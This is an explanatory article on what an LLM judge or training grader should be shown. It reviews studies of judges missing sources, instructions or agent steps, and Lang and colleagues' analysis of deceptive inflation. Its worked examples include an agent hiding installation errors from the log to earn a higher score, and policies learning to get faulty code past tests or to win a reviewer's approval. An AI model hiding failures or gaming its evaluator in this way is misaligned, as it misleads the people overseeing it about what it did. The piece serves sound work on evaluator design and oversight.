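*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives an example in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

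The study, published in October 2026, varied only what judges saw on seven public benchmarks. All three researchers work for the company Hosho. Their most important experiment used 1,080 responses that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B had written to instructions containing 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the defects it saw in each response, the model that had written the response used the list to revise it, and the program checked it again.

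| Feedback | Requirements met | Met before, broken by the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% | – |
| Judge that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 56 |
| Judge that also saw the instruction | 88% | 64 |
| Exact list of the failed requirements | 90% | 13 |

Revising from the uninformed judge's reports fixed about as many requirements as plain revision did (90 against 98) but broke 331, six times as many as plain revision broke. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the rest were side effects of edits aimed at something else. Over three rounds of this process on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

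Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge, so the researchers also tested a more realistic case in which the judge saw the user's request but not its requirements on format, length and wording. This could happen if those requirements were in a system prompt that the judge didn't receive. Revising responses using the judge's report lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, whereas revising the same responses without a report raised it by 6 points.

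The results of the other two tests are less clear. In question answering, the judge saw the question but not the source, and correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. Revising without a report did about as badly, at 74%. In arithmetic, revising without a report was the worst option, cutting correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge's feedback left them at 85%, a drop that could be due to chance. So only the instruction-following test shows that an uninformed report is worse than no report. When the researchers later replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, informed feedback raised scores by 7 points on instructions, 16 on questions and 6 on arithmetic, while uninformed feedback lowered them by 9, 7 and 4.

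The researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance, and 32 of the 81 they tested met the criterion. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

### How much of the source is enough?

A judge may need only a small part of the source. For 166 answers based on retrieved passages, the researchers picked the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. A judge that saw only these sentences found 90.8% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 92.7% for a judge that saw the whole source. The judge with less text also made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer compared with 3.36.

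The researchers conclude that about a tenth of the source provides almost all of the benefit to the judge. Recall alone is weak support for this, because a judge that saw everything except the selected sentences still found 87% of the errors. But its false complaints nearly tripled, so these sentences seem to matter mainly because they stop the judge from objecting to true statements. The figures are less certain than those from the revision experiment, because this was a single run and a language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error.

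Selecting evidence this way during training could also give the policy partial control over what the judge reads. The search starts from the claims in the answer, so if an answer leaves out an inconvenient fact, the search may never reach the passage that contains it.

Accurate material can also make a judge less accurate, so a developer can't decide what to show it just by checking whether the material is true. A judge of news summaries had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 when it saw only the summary and 0.769 when it also saw the article. When researchers added a correct, human-written summary alongside the article, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618, probably because the judge objected to true sentences that the human summary didn't mention. On questions with one right answer, however, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points even when the judge already had the source.

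### Judges that see only an agent's reply

An agent's final reply often leaves out how the agent got there. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what a judge misses as a result. It simulated a customer-support desk where a script handled every case correctly, then created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in each. In 200 of them the reply stayed exactly the same, for instance when the run skipped the eligibility check before issuing a refund.

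A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on their type. It might seem to have caught a good share of them. But it flagged the original, correct runs just as often, since it received the same text in both cases. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged),

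which was zero here. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as the information it saw, so a developer who gives a judge more to read also has to ask the judge to assess it. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A judge told to check the steps mostly failed to check the reply. In 50 runs, the reply contained one of four invented promises. The judge caught the one about a voucher in all eight runs where it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

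How much a reply-only judge misses depends on the type of fault. Mohammadi had a language model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a program found faults in 13. In all 13 the agent had stopped too early, which changes the reply. The reply-only judge caught 11 of them but also flagged 18 of the 47 cases that the program passed. The step-checking judge caught 6 of the 13 and flagged 4 of the 47. The numbers are small, the program couldn't recognise every type of fault, and the same model acted as both agent and judge. Still, the results suggest that hiding the steps would do less harm with this agent than the 200 invisible faults imply.

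### Removing an agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) removed web agents' reasoning from what several judges saw, leaving the actions and screenshots. The judges then recognised fewer real successes, with recall falling by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The purpose of an action was probably harder to identify without the reasoning. However, misleading reasoning raises false positives when judges can see it.

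The loss can be much smaller. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. When the judges had three screenshots of each run, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen2.5-VL-72B's at 83.8%. With 16 lower-resolution screenshots and no reasoning, the two judges reached 91.2% and 86.5%. The extra screenshots therefore helped more than the reasoning did. The people who labelled the runs had also read the reasoning, so if it influenced their labels, these figures exaggerate its value.

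An agent's reasoning can contain useful evidence. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a classifier that read only an agent's reasoning ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task about 89% of the time. That result comes from one model and 37 tasks, and the researchers still left reasoning out of their own method. The result also gives little indication of how informative the reasoning would remain if an agent were earning reward from the classifier.

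### When hiding a failure pays

Withholding part of what happened is riskier in training than in a single evaluation, because a policy can learn to fail where the evaluator isn't looking. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics. Let s be everything that happened in a run, G(s) its true value and O(s) the part the evaluator sees. The evaluator has some belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what really happened, and values the run at

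G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum covers every possible run s′. Standard training from human comparisons assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so it ends up rewarding G_obs instead of G.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. In a version with made-up values, a working installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. Installation works half the time, and when it does, the log reports success. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so the score is 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2.

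| What the agent does | True average value | Average score from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Hiding errors earns the highest score, even though showing them is best. Hiding them would stop earning the highest score only if the evaluator took an empty log to mean a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

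Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. On average, the trained policy makes the evaluator overestimate its runs by more than a truly optimal policy would, and it gets a higher score. A more suspicious evaluator may cause a different problem, which they call overjustification. Some software prints nothing when it installs correctly, so an agent may fill the log with details nobody wants to prove to a suspicious evaluator that it did the work. The evaluator then underestimates the policy less, but the policy's true value also falls.

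Lang and colleagues assume that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. They compare a policy that gets the best possible score from the evaluator without being truly optimal with a truly optimal policy that doesn't get the best score. They prove that the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A limited view doesn't always cause trouble, since the same policy may be best by both the evaluator's score and the true objective. There would also be no gap if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaves, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

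A developer can try to correct for what the evaluator couldn't see by modelling the evaluator's beliefs during training. In four small simulations, this method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, and ordinary training found it in none. But if two events always look the same to the evaluator, the developer can't learn from its choices whether it would value them differently.

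They also mention mixing partial evaluations with complete ones, which take more resources. This can require large penalties. In the installation example, if the evaluator inspected one run in ten completely, the agent would still gain by hiding errors unless the penalty for each hidden failure it found were more than about 39 points instead of 6.

### Four questions for each item

A developer who wants to decide what a judge should see can ask four questions about each piece of information:

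1. **How accurate is it?** Using outputs with known answers, measure how often the item points to the right verdict. Also find out whether it reveals faults that nothing else in the prompt would show.
2. **Who controls it?** If the graded system can change the item without improving its work, the accuracy measured today won't last through training.
3. **Can anyone check it?** If a program can, let it do so, and give the judge the result instead of the claim.
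4. **How strongly does the evaluator defer to it?** Run the judge with and without the item, and count the verdicts it corrects and the ones it spoils. Count good and faulty outputs separately, because a judge that simply flags more will look better on the faulty ones.

The count in the last question doesn't assume, as the earlier deference formula does, that the judge defers equally often whether it is right or wrong. The count resembles the balancing test in Rule 403, but a developer can measure both sides.

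For a one-off evaluation, the count can be enough to decide whether the grader should see an item, unless the system has already learned to exploit that item. In training, the developer should first consider whether the policy controls the item and whether anyone can check it. If the policy controls it and nobody can check it, the grader shouldn't see it, however accurate it is now. But if the item is the only sign of whether the work succeeded, withholding it lets the policy hide failures, so the developer has to find other evidence or avoid rewarding that task.

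| Item | During training | In a one-off evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | Withhold | Withhold |
| Test log from the developer's own script | Show, but keep some tests secret | Show |
| Earlier reviewer's note | Check its specific points and withhold its verdict | Get a first verdict without it, then show it if testing supports this |
| Chain of thought | Withhold from the grader | Show the actions, and add the reasoning only if it helps |

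An author's name can be accurate evidence of an answer's quality, since some models are better than others. But an evaluation is supposed to find out how good a model is, and if the judge uses the name, the score partly reflects what people already believed. A weak model that has improved will then get too little credit. Even if a program can confirm who wrote an answer, that doesn't show the answer is right. The name belongs in the prompt only when the task depends on it, such as deciding whether an email really came from its supposed sender.

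A test log is harder to fake if the developer's script produces it, but the agent still controls the code being tested. Suppose half of an agent's programs are correct and pass every test, and 20% of the faulty ones also pass. A judge that followed the log would be right 90% of the time. If training taught the agent to get 60% of its faulty programs past the tests, the judge would be right only 70% of the time, even though the log was still accurate. Tests that the agent never trains on would expose the change. Withholding the log would be worse, because the judge would have to find every fault by reading the code.

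**An earlier reviewer's note** usually mixes a verdict with reasons. A program can check a specific reason, such as "The agent never checked eligibility," against the record, but it can't check a verdict like "poor work." The verdict is worth showing only if the reviewer is accurate enough for the judge in question. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.7 needed a more accurate reviewer than Sonnet 4.6 did. A developer should also ask what the reviewer saw, because a reviewer that lacked the instruction or the source may produce complaints like those that broke 331 requirements. If the policy has trained against the reviewer model, it may have learned to win that model's approval, and the note is no longer independent evidence.

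**A chain of thought** is informative in the tests above, but the policy writes all of it. A program can check its statements about actions against the record, but can't confirm what the model intended. That is reason enough to withhold it from a training grader, and a separate reason is to keep it monitorable. The developer should compensate with fuller records of what the agent did, as the extra screenshots did for the phone agents. In an evaluation, the developer can test whether the reasoning still helps a judge that has those records. If the judge marks many real successes as failures without the reasoning, a person could review the failures before anyone relies on the score.

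Testing items one at a time can still miss how they interact. The human-written summary did little harm to a judge that had no article, but it cancelled most of the article's benefit when the judge had both. Once the developer has settled on a prompt, it is worth comparing that prompt with versions that each leave out one item. With four items, this takes five runs per output, while testing every combination takes 16.
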